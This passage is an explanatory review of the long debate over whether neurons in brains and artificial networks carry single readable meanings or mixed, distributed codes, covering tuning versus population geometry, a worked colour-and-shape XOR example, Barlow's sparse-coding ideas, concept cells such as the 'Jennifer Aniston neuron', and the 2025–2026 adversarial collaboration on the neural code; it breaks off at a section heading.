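# Interpretable versus mixed neural representations: the debate in neuroscience and machine learning

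## What the disagreement is about

Brains and artificial neural networks both carry information in the joint activity of many simple units called neurons. A neuron in a brain is a nerve cell that sends electrical pulses to other cells, while a neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation that turns many input numbers into one. A representation is the pattern of activity by which a group of neurons carries information about something, such as an object's colour. Since the mid-twentieth century, neuroscientists, and later machine-learning researchers, have disagreed about what a good representation looks like.

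On one view, each neuron, or at least each identifiable direction in the activity of a group of neurons, represents one thing a person could name, such as an edge at a certain angle, a face or the colour red. On the opposing view, a capable system mixes many variables in every neuron, and the information can be read only from the group as a whole. These views lead to different research methods. A neuroscientist who expects one meaning per neuron looks for the stimulus that drives each cell, and may set aside cells that respond to nothing nameable. One who expects mixing records hundreds of cells and analyses them together. AI researchers studying how a network reaches its outputs must decide whether to inspect its neurons directly or train a second network to extract readable features from them.

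Recent results seem to conflict. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, 2026) describes recordings from 43 regions of mouse cortex in which most neurons were generalists and specialists were the exceptions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models contain neurons that are sparse and can be described concisely. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are its readable parts. The phrase "interpretable versus mixed" covers three questions that need to be separated before these findings can be weighed against each other: what single neurons respond to, how many independent directions the population's activity uses, and whether each variable has its own direction.

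### Neurons, tuning and activity space

The older way of describing a neural code starts with a single neuron's tuning, which is how its activity depends on what is happening. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives the classic example. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats edges at different angles and found that many neurons in the primary visual cortex changed their firing rate with the angle. A bell-shaped curve describes this dependence well, with the rate highest at one preferred angle and falling on either side.

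A neuron tuned to one variable has pure selectivity, and a neuron tuned to several has mixed selectivity. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) require that the variables be statistically independent, and they distinguish linear from nonlinear mixing. Mixing is linear if a weighted sum of the variables can express the neuron's activity, and nonlinear otherwise. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by using regression to predict a neuron's firing rate from the task variables. One significant coefficient indicates pure selectivity, and several indicate linear mixing. If adding products of variables, such as colour times shape, markedly improves the prediction on held-out data, the neuron mixes nonlinearly.

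The other way to describe a code is by the activity of the whole population of neurons. Activity space has one axis for each neuron, so the population's activity at any moment is a single point. Each experimental condition, such as a red circle on the screen, produces a point, and the distances between all pairs of points make up the geometry of the representation. The representation's dimensionality is the number of independent directions that the points occupy. A recording of 500 neurons has a space with 500 axes, but if all the points lie on a single plane, the representation has only two dimensions.

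Geometry matters because it affects what other neurons can do with the activity. Researchers usually assess this with a linear readout, in which a downstream neuron multiplies the activity of each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. This is equivalent to placing a flat boundary in activity space (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), with the conditions in which the neuron should fire on one side and those in which it should stay silent on the other. Real neurons can certainly do this much and may be able to do more, so a linear readout shows what information is available in one simple step.

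### Colour and shape

Suppose an object is either red or blue, and either a triangle or a circle, which gives four conditions. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) use these two variables, color and shape, to explain their measurements in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, and they are enough to separate the three questions. The table gives the activity, in arbitrary units, of five imaginary neurons in each condition.

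| Condition | Colour neuron | Shape neuron | Neuron A | Neuron B | Conjunction neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue triangle | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Red triangle | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |

In a grid with one column per neuron and one row per condition, each column shows one neuron's tuning, and each row shows the population's response to one condition as a point in activity space. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) arranges real recordings in this kind of grid. Much of the argument between the single-neuron and population approaches comes from whether researchers read the grid by column or by row.

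The first population contains only the colour neuron and the shape neuron. Both are pure, and the four conditions sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. A downstream neuron might have to fire for any subset of the four conditions, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible labellings. Two are trivial (always fire, never fire). Eight single out one condition from the other three, and a line can cut off any corner of a square. Four depend on colour alone or on shape alone, and a line down or across the middle handles those. The downstream neuron can therefore produce 14 of the 16 labellings.

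The remaining two are "exactly one of red and triangle", which logicians call exclusive-or (XOR), and its mirror image, "both or neither". In each, the conditions that need the same answer sit at opposite corners, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. For XOR, let the colour neuron have weight *u*, the shape neuron weight *v*, and the downstream neuron threshold *t*. The downstream neuron fires for the red circle only if *u* > *t*, and for the blue triangle only if *v* > *t*, so *u* + *v* > 2*t*. It stays silent for the blue circle only if *t* is zero or more, which makes 2*t* at least as large as *t*. So *u* + *v* > *t*, and the neuron also fires for the red triangle, where it should be silent. Tye and colleagues work through a nearly identical case with a stimulus and a context, but they count a labelling and its mirror image as one and so speak of a single failure.

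Rotating the axes of the space by 45 degrees, while the square stays where it is, replaces the two pure neurons with neurons A and B. Neuron B also has a constant baseline of 0.71, because a nerve cell cannot fire at a negative rate. This baseline moves the square without changing its shape. Both neurons are mixed. They both fire more for triangles, but red increases A's firing and decreases B's. An experimenter who recorded only neuron A could not tell a red circle from a blue triangle, because both produce its middle level of activity.

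At the population level, the square still has sides of length 1 and diagonals of 1.41, the representation still has two dimensions, and the same 14 labellings are readable. Colour also still has its own direction, though it is now at an angle to the neurons' axes. Subtracting B from A gives 0.71 for both red objects and −0.71 for both blue ones, whatever their shape. This kind of code, in which each variable has an independent direction, is called factorised or disentangled. Kriegeskorte and Wei state the general rule that tuning determines geometry but not the reverse, because rotating the points produces new tuning curves without changing any of the distances.

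Nonlinear mixing does change the geometry. Adding the conjunction neuron, which fires only for a red triangle, to the colour and shape neurons moves the red triangle's point out of the plane containing the other three, so the four points form a tetrahedron. A downstream neuron can then read out any of the 16 labellings. For "exactly one", it can add the activities of the colour and shape neurons and subtract twice the activity of the conjunction neuron. The sums are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of one half separates them. Other weights and thresholds give the other labellings, because three weights and a threshold are four adjustable numbers for four conditions, and no plane contains all four points.

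The purity of individual neurons is a poor guide to the capacity of a population. In the population with three dimensions, two of the three neurons are pure. Every neuron in the rotated population is mixed, yet that population can do no more than the pure pair. Mixing adds dimensions only if it is nonlinear and the mixed neurons differ from one another. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a hundred copies of the same conjunction neuron add no more than one does. With four conditions the gain is modest, from 14 labellings to 16, but the share of labellings that needs extra dimensions grows quickly with the number of conditions.

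The conjunction neuron disrupts the separate directions for colour and shape. In the square, going from blue to red moves the point by the same step for circles and triangles. With the conjunction neuron present, the step for triangles has an extra component, and the two steps point 45 degrees apart. Suppose a downstream neuron learns to tell red from blue using triangles only, with its boundary midway between the two examples. It will weight the colour neuron and the conjunction neuron equally, with a threshold of 1. A red circle then gives a sum of exactly 1, so the slightest noise determines the answer. Kaufman and colleagues list this difficulty in generalising among the disadvantages of nonlinear mixing. Its severity depends on how strongly the conjunction neuron fires. If it fired at only 0.2, colour learned on triangles would carry over to circles comfortably. All 16 labellings would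 remain readable in principle, but "exactly one" would tolerate little noise.

The number of dimensions does not determine which variables have directions. In another population, the colour neuron is paired with a neuron that fires when the stimulus is red or a triangle, but not both. The conditions again occupy the corners of a square, but in a different order. There are still two dimensions and 14 readable labellings, but the blue triangle and the red triangle are now at opposite corners, so "triangle" is one of the two labellings that no linear readout can produce. This code would suit an animal that needs the XOR rule and has no use for shape. Something like it can develop with training. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes activity that became increasingly low-dimensional as animals learned an XOR rule, while readouts of the rule generalised better.

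Recordings also show that these questions can have different answers. Fascianelli and colleagues analysed 205 neurons from one monkey and 188 from another, all in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in following rules. A picture signalled whether the monkey should look at the same target as on the previous trial or switch to the other. The task had eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. In the first monkey, a linear readout could recover almost all of the 35 splits while the picture was on screen, a sign of high dimensionality. Far fewer splits passed the stricter test of generalising to conditions left out of training. The split by picture shape passed only in the first monkey, and the split by rule only in the second. The two animals were equally accurate, but when the researchers looked again at reaction times after seeing the neural difference,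 they found that these differed too. Two monkeys are too few to show how common either pattern is, but a list of what each neuron responds to, or a count of dimensions, would not have revealed the difference between them.

Models of neural circuits show the same separation on a larger scale. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026), a commentary in *Neuron*, discusses models by Pezon and colleagues in which population activity stays low-dimensional while the selectivity of single neurons ranges from ordered to fully random.

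### What a person can read and what a neuron can use

"Interpretable" can also mean interpretable to a researcher or to another neuron. A researcher who studies neurons one at a time wants a short description of each, such as "this neuron signals red". By that standard, the colour neuron is interpretable and neuron A is not. A downstream neuron receives many inputs at once and does not need a description of any of them. It can obtain colour from neurons A and B with one subtraction, which is no harder than using the colour neuron's output. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that mixing in single neurons poses little problem for the brain areas that receive their signals.

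The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. A population of the colour and shape neurons is very easy for a person to interpret, but a linear readout cannot detect from it whether exactly one of the two features is present. Whether people find a feature meaningful is a fact about people, so *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) treats it as something to measure with behavioural tasks.

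Tuning may matter to the brain as well as to the experimenter. The claim that rotation changes nothing for a downstream neuron assumes that noise is equal in every direction of activity space. In many models of neurons, noise grows with the firing rate, and Kriegeskorte and Wei say that how best to treat such noise is unresolved. Rotation can also change how much energy a code uses. Summed over the four conditions, the colour and shape neurons produce 4 units of activity, while neurons A and B produce 5.66 to convey the same information. Tye and colleagues make the general point that pure and linearly mixed codes are equivalent for a linear readout, but the pure code uses less energy when activity cannot be negative.

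### The adversarial collaboration

In 2025 eight researchers with different stakes in these questions agreed to work on them together. They were Meenakshi Khosla and Marcus Benna of the University of California San Diego, Nancy Kanwisher of MIT, Stefano Fusi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia, Tatiana Engel of Princeton, David Klindt of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Carsen Stringer of the Janelia research campus. They joined through the "generative adversarial collaborations" scheme of the annual Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN). Under CCN's *call for proposals*, people with opposing views debate in public, write a joint position paper that does not have to reach a consensus, and report their progress a year later.

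CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2025) lists an opening debate titled "Geometry is all you need vs. Tuning matters" at the University of Amsterdam on 13 August 2025, with Fusi and Klindt for geometry and Kanwisher and Khosla for tuning. CCN invites participants to exaggerate their positions for the sake of argument, so the line-up is only a rough guide to what each believes. In their proposal, Khosla, Kanwisher and colleagues complained that researchers use single terms such as "modularity" for several concepts, and several terms for the same concept.

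In the example, that debate is about whether it matters that a brain contains the colour and shape neurons instead of A and B. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had already offered evidence for the tuning side. If the neurons' axes were arbitrary, each brain should have its own rotation. They found instead that the axes agreed between individuals, between artificial networks of different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. This is good evidence that the axes are not accidental, but weaker evidence that neurons are pure, since two brains could both have the mixed neurons A and B.

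Theorists have begun to work out when such agreement should occur. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) identifies conditions under which only one set of tuning curves is optimal. Roughly, the curves must differ enough from one another that any rotation would make the code worse. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with sufficiently minimal means, similarity in the geometry of adjacent layers implies that their single units also agree. How far real brains meet either set of conditions is a separate question.

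The schedule's other debate, with statements from Engel, Klindt, Kriegeskorte and Benna, asked whether there is a "right" way to choose variables. The choice affects whether a neuron counts as pure or mixed. An experimenter who had chosen "red triangle" as a variable would classify the conjunction neuron as pure. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise, which is mixed if those are two variables and pure if the variable is praise. The choice also affects whether a code is factorised. The population with the colour neuron and the "exactly one" neuron is factorised for colour and the XOR rule, but not for colour and shape. Dimensionality does not depend on the choice of variables, only on where the points lie. In a shorter slot, Stringer addressed whether the classical coding schemes are outdated even for the primary sensory areas, where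 pure tuning has its strongest support.

Klindt presented the group's update at the following year's conference, on 4 August 2026, for all the original members except Stringer. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code*, trace the field's apparently contradictory findings to four sources of confusion:

- Frameworks such as mixed selectivity, modularity and sparse coding lack consistent operational definitions.
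- Some frameworks describe the tuning of single neurons and others the geometry of populations.
- Many of the properties in dispute depend on the variables that a researcher uses to describe the responses.
- Many frameworks come without criteria that an experiment could test.

AI researchers usually call an artificial neuron "polysemantic" if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. This adds to the first problem, because the word is easily mistaken for a synonym of "mixed". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the two terms, explaining that mixed selectivity concerns combinations of task variables and that the analyses behind it give every variable a value on every trial. For example, an object always has some colour and some shape. The features in the AI models, by contrast, are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input.

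The group proposes giving each framework a precise definition, an explicit statement of what it describes and which choices it depends on, and a testable signature with a standard example. Its members argue that many of the contradictions are complementary descriptions of the same code at different levels of analysis or in different coordinates. This is true of the square and its rotation, which differ only in their axes, but it cannot be true of the square and the tetrahedron, because a downstream neuron can compute "exactly one" from the tetrahedron but not from the square. Only recordings can show whether a given population resembles the square or the tetrahedron.

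## The case for neurons with one meaning each

The oldest position in the debate is that neurons, at least those furthest from the sense organs, each represent one thing. In the example of colour and shape, its proponents would expect to find the colour, shape or conjunction neuron in a brain rather than neurons A and B. Few of them have believed that a single cell represents each object. Most have held that whatever an animal perceives corresponds to a small number of active neurons, each with its own meaning. Critics have often argued only against the claim that each object has a single cell.

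### From the pontifical cell to the grandmother cell

In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined a "pontifical" cell, influenced by all the other cells, to which consciousness was attached. The physiologist Charles Sherrington used the phrase in 1940 but rejected the idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy" of cells. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces how something like James's cell returned through experiments on vision.

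Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex and found a series of types. Simple cells fired for an edge at a certain angle in a certain place. Complex cells fired for the same edge anywhere within a larger area, and hypercomplex cells needed a more specific stimulus, such as an edge of limited length. Cells later in the series were more selective about shape and more tolerant of changes in position. Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1965 that it was anyone's guess how far such an analysis could go.

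In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted "gnostic" neurons, each responding to a complex stimulus such as a face, a hand or an emotional expression. He expected these neurons to be grouped in "gnostic fields", so that damage to one field would destroy recognition of one category. He based this on evidence from brain damage. Some people with injuries to the underside of the temporal lobe can no longer recognise faces, and monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, in the same part of the brain, have trouble learning to tell visual stimuli apart.

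The term "grandmother cell" comes from a comic story that Jerome Lettvin of MIT told his students around 1969, without knowing of Konorski's proposal. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, from any angle, in photographs or caricatures. The surgeon removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel, who still remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Neither Lettvin nor Konorski held that only one cell represents each person, and Gross's definition also allows many identical grandmother cells, so the familiar objection that a person would forget her grandmother when one cell died does not apply to their views.

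Gross and his colleagues, who knew Konorski's book, soon found neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces. For some years these were the best evidence for grandmother cells, but Gross concluded that most of them did not meet a strict definition, because even the most selective face cells usually also fired more weakly to several other faces, and different cells responded to different aspects of a face. He thought it more likely that a group of such cells represents each individual. There was also little good evidence of equivalent cells for fruit or tree branches, although training could make some cells in the region very specific to arbitrary objects.

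### Barlow's neuron doctrine

Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, gave the single-neuron view its most careful statement. In 1972 Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, put forward five propositions, which he called dogmas. In paraphrase:

1. To understand nervous function, one must study interactions between cells, and not anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
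3. Development and experience match each neuron's "trigger feature", the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the very numerous high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word.
5. Rapid firing in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

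The second and fourth propositions concern sparseness, meaning that few neurons are active at a time. The first is about the level at which to study the brain, the third is about where tuning comes from, and the fifth is about what a firing rate means. None assigns one cell to each object. The fourth comes closest, because it gives each high-level neuron a meaning. But Barlow thought that a scene needs several active neurons, much as a sentence needs several words, and that a single cell could not capture every aspect of something seen. He called these high-level neurons "cardinal" cells, because cardinals rank below a pope and there are more of them.

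The vision scientist David Marr accepted part of the first proposition. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces a passage in which he agreed that nothing else in the brain monitors what the cells are doing, so their activity is the final correlate of perception. But he argued that describing each cell's activity would not be enough to understand the system, because the description leaves out the problem the system is solving. This objection applies equally to a description of the whole population, so it does not favour mixed codes.

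### One electrode at a time

The method of recording favoured Barlow's view. For decades an experimenter typically lowered one electrode until it picked up a cell, tried stimuli until the cell fired strongly, plotted its tuning and went on to the next cell. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, say the search for each neuron's best stimulus hugely increased knowledge of how the brain is organised. But an experimenter who varies only the angle of an edge can discover tuning only to angle. If the cell's response also depends on the animal's posture or on an expected reward, that dependence looks like noise. Vaccari and colleagues warn that some apparently selective neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody tested thoroughly. They also say that many older studies of the parietal cortex, a region that combines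 vision with movement, presented rare "pure" cells as typical.

Recording cells separately also makes it easy to overlook information in their joint activity, such as the difference between two neurons' activity. The method has an opposite bias against finding very selective neurons, since one that responds to one face in ten thousand will probably stay silent for a whole session and go undetected. Recording hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, as in the mouse cortex recordings described by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reduces the first bias more than the second.

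### Redundancy and the cost of an impulse

Barlow used information theory to explain why he expected few neurons to be active. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the cortex recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. A message with probability *P* carries −log *P* of information, so rare messages carry more than common ones. If messages carry *H* on average and last *T* seconds, and the channel can carry at most *C* per second, the redundancy is 1 − *H*/(*CT*), the share of capacity left unused.

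Barlow assumed that a nerve fibre either carries an impulse in a given short interval or does not, and that the relay can vary only the average number of impulses. The relay reduces redundancy by using the outputs with the fewest impulses for common inputs and those with more impulses for rare inputs. A morning newspaper similarly saves space by leaving out expected events, such as last night's sunset.

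Barlow's worked example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. The four input patterns can be paired with the four output patterns in 24 ways, all of them reversible. If A and B both fire fairly rarely, and B hardly ever fires without A, his rule gives the code below. He specified only the order of the frequencies, so the percentages are illustrative.

| Input | Share of intervals | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
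|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A alone | 11% | 1 | X alone | 1 |
| A and B | 8% | 2 | Y alone | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

Over 100 intervals, the number of impulses falls from 28 in the input fibres, A and B, to 21 in the output fibres, X and Y. Y repeats B, while X fires when exactly one of A and B does (XOR). Barlow pointed out that nobody could describe a fibre like X adequately by its response to either input alone. The outputs are also nearly independent. A and B fire together in 8% of intervals, compared with the 1.7% expected if they were unrelated. X and Y fire together in 1%, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

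Barlow expected a series of such relays to end in neurons whose single impulses each signalled a complex feature. He also speculated, for entertainment, that only a few neurons, and perhaps only one, might be active at the highest level at any instant. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, which amounts to about 53 bits a second if every word is equally likely. A brain that activated one of a million equally likely cells every tenth of a second would convey about 200 bits a second, although each cell would fire only about once a day.

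Forty years later Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew part of this argument. Saving impulses and saving neurons lead to opposite codes. A code that uses few neurons makes each one active often and in many different messages, the reverse of what he had described in 1972. Anatomy also counts against compression, since capacity seems to grow on the way into the brain. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons.

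Barlow's new argument for sparse codes was that they make learning easier. To learn that a certain sight predicts food, an animal has to estimate how often that sight occurs. If a neuron fires only for that sight, the animal can use the neuron's activity as the count. In a heavily overlapping code, every neuron that is active for the sight is also active for others, which distort the estimate. A correction can remove the average error but not the extra variability, so learning becomes slower or less reliable. In the simpler of two models that Barlow studied with Tony Gardner-Medwin, counting *R* different inputs reliably took about *R* neurons, although log₂ *R* would be enough to tell them apart. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 1,000 neurons instead of 10. Their other model, with modifiable connections between neurons, needed fewer than the first but still far more than log₂ *R*.

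### Sparse coding

Barlow's principles did not by themselves predict which features a neuron would come to prefer. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), tested whether sparseness could account for the edge detectors that Hubel and Wiesel had found. They treated a small image as a sum of patterns, or basis functions, *φ*ᵢ, each multiplied by an activity *a*ᵢ:

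*I*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*x*, *y*)

The program looked for patterns and activities that minimised a cost with two terms:

*E* = Σₓᵧ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*x*, *y*)]² + *λ* Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ/*σ*)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the image. The second penalises activity that is spread over many units, with *λ* setting its importance and *σ* the scale of activity. One version of the penalty was *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²). With *σ* set to 1, two units that each have activity 1 give a total penalty of 2 log 2, about 1.39. One unit with activity 1.41 has the same sum of squares but gives a penalty of log 3, about 1.10. Two other penalties gave similar results.

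Learning alternated between two steps. For each image, the program held the patterns fixed and adjusted the activities until the cost had almost stopped falling. After every 100 images, it changed each pattern slightly in the direction that would reduce the remaining error, in proportion to how active that pattern had been. The training images were 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. The 192 patterns started out random and settled after about 4,000 updates.

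Most of the learned patterns were short edges or stripes, each with its own position, angle and scale, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, does not produce such localised patterns from natural images. The learned patterns were less elongated, however, averaging 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. Olshausen and Field also did not explain direction selectivity or the strongly nonlinear responses of later visual areas.

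The experiment shows that optimising for accuracy and sparseness is enough to produce readable features from natural images, without anyone building them in by hand. It does not show that the brain minimises the same objective. The sparseness penalty also explains why the axes of a code might matter. Rotating the activities and the patterns together leaves the reconstruction unchanged but alters the penalty, which is therefore lower for some axes than for others. The resulting units are not "pure" in the strict sense, since each depends on position, angle and scale at once, but a person can read them because that combination is what we call an edge.

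*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended the approach to codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. The sparse autoencoders used by AI researchers similarly balance accurate reconstruction against keeping few elements active.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best-known evidence for neurons that represent something as specific as a grandmother, rather than an edge, comes from people with epilepsy. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for forming memories.

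In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers chose the pictures that had made at least one neuron respond, and in a later session showed three to eight different views of whatever each one depicted. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time. A response counted if it exceeded the baseline average by five standard deviations and included at least two impulses between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

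A neuron in one patient's hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself but did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A third recording showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which looks somewhat similar. The patient had identified both buildings as the Opera House, so the responses matched what the patient thought the pictures showed.

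Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded reliably to different views of the same thing. For 38 of the 51, that thing was a person, for six a building, for five an animal and for two a food. Eight of the 132 also responded selectively to a written name. Of the 993 units, 650 were "multi-units", signals that may combine several neurons.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each neuron codes for one concept. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects, although six of those eight were multi-units and may have combined two cells. The researchers' better argument was that they could show only a tiny fraction of the things a patient knew, yet within half an hour they found pictures that made cells fire, which suggested that each cell would also respond to pictures of other things. The same reasoning implies that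 many cells respond to each concept. *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the researchers' article in Scientific American, points out that finding the only Aniston neuron in a brain by chance would be extremely unlikely.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues quantified this argument in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), using data from 1,425 units in 11 patients. They assumed that a neuron either responds to a stimulus or does not, and that all neurons respond to the same fraction of stimuli. They calculated how probable each fraction was, given how many units had responded and to how many pictures. The most likely range was 0.2% to 1%, with an average estimate of 0.54% under the stricter definition of a response.

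If 0.54% of neurons respond to a typical stimulus, that is about 5 million cells in a region with about a billion. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them. Such a neuron could easily be mistaken for a grandmother cell. If a person were shown 88 unrelated pictures, the neuron would have a 62% chance of responding to none, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and an 8% chance of responding to more. Nearly four in five of the neurons that responded would therefore appear selective for a single picture.

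The assumption that all neurons are equally selective is doubtful. If every neuron responds to 0.54% of stimuli, Waydo and colleagues' model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the recordings averaged about 8. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that a single level of selectivity fitted a later set of recordings very badly. A model with two groups of cells fitted the hippocampus well, with about 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% to only about 0.1%. The small group would produce about two thirds of all responses, so the neurons that researchers report are far from typical. Using Waydo and colleagues' estimate of how many objects a person knows, a typical cell would respond to between 10 and 30 concepts, which is far fewer than a rate of 0.54% would imply but still more than one.

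Cells that never fire add to the uncertainty. Waydo and colleagues note that a four-wire electrode in the hippocampus lies within range of 120 to 140 neurons, but researchers usually identify between one and five of them. They regard their own figure as an upper bound. They also consider that the neurons may signal how recent or familiar something is, in which case each might respond to one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of items that the memory system is currently tracking.

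### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers used findings like these to defend localist models, in which each unit stands for one word, object or simple concept. In his 2009 *Psychological Review* paper, *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*, he argued against researchers who dismissed such models as biologically implausible and preferred distributed representations. Zimmer (2009) summarised the message in a *Discover* column as a call to take Lettvin's fictional surgeon seriously.

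Bowers argued that critics misunderstood what a localist model predicts. In a localist model of reading, the unit for "trap" becomes partly active when the word is "trip", because the words share most of their letters. The unit still stands for "trap". Similarly, a neuron that fires weakly for a second face may still represent only the first. Bowers concluded that localist models explained single-cell recordings better than the distributed representations that rival networks usually learned.

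David Plaut and James McClelland, who had helped to develop those networks, replied in the same journal in 2010. They argued that Bowers took too narrow a view of distributed representations, which can also be sparse and contain highly selective units. They thought the more basic difficulty was saying what a localist unit means. For example, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, in a recording the next day. It could be an Aniston neuron that a related person partly activates, as Bowers would say, a neuron for the women in *Friends*, or a member of two overlapping groups of neurons.

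All of these readings predict that the two actresses would be related, so that fact does not decide between the readings. The number of concepts each neuron responds to is more informative. A strictly localist code allows millions of neurons per concept but only one concept per neuron, and both statistical estimates put the number of concepts per neuron well above one. This favours Plaut and McClelland, but not conclusively, because the estimates treat all responses above a threshold alike. They cannot distinguish a neuron with one strong preference and many weaker responses from one with many equal preferences. A direct test would have to compare how strongly a neuron responds to thousands of different things, more than any patient has time to view.

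The location of the cells further weakens Bowers's case. His models concern the recognition of words and objects, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Concept cells probably help to store new memories about Jennifer Aniston and are not needed to recognise her. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) also objects that there are no reported cases of a patient losing recognition of a single, highly familiar object. This is weaker evidence, because if millions of cells represent each object and are scattered among the cells for other objects, no natural injury would remove one set and spare the rest.

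### What a sparse code is good for

The practical arguments for readable neurons do not depend on settling that dispute. One is that such neurons allow fast learning with little interference. Suppose someone learns that a colleague plays the cello. If separate groups of neurons represent the colleague and the cello, strengthening the connections between the groups can store the fact after one conversation. If each item activated a random half of all neurons, the representations of any two people would share about half of their active cells, and the new connections would link the cello to everyone else too. If each item activated only 0.54% of neurons, Waydo and colleagues' figure, about one in 185 of the cells active for one item would also be active for an unrelated item.

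Another argument is that other cells can easily use the signal from a neuron with one meaning. Barlow suggested in 1961 that if a neuron's impulses were rare and informative enough, a response such as salivation could become linked directly to that neuron, with no need to detect a combination. This matters more while an animal is still learning which of its many neurons predict food than once the right weights are in place, when a linear readout can use neurons like A and B too.

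Both advantages come from sparseness and do not require a neuron to have exactly one meaning. A cell that responds to 50 things out of 30,000 causes little more interference than one that responds to a single thing. The arguments therefore support Barlow's cardinal cells at least as well as grandmother cells. Sparseness also has a drawback, which Barlow acknowledged in 2001. Overlap is harmful when an animal must tell two things apart, but useful when a lesson about one should apply to the other. If the neurons for two dogs had nothing in common, an animal bitten by one dog would learn nothing about the other.

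## The case for learned, distributed representations

The psychologists and computer scientists who revived neural networks in the 1980s, known as connectionists, held that knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) set out their case for distributed codes. A local code has one unit per item, whereas a distributed code represents each item by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. The overlap between patterns, which lets a lesson about one dog apply to another, was central to the connectionists' case.

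### Generalisation, new concepts and damage

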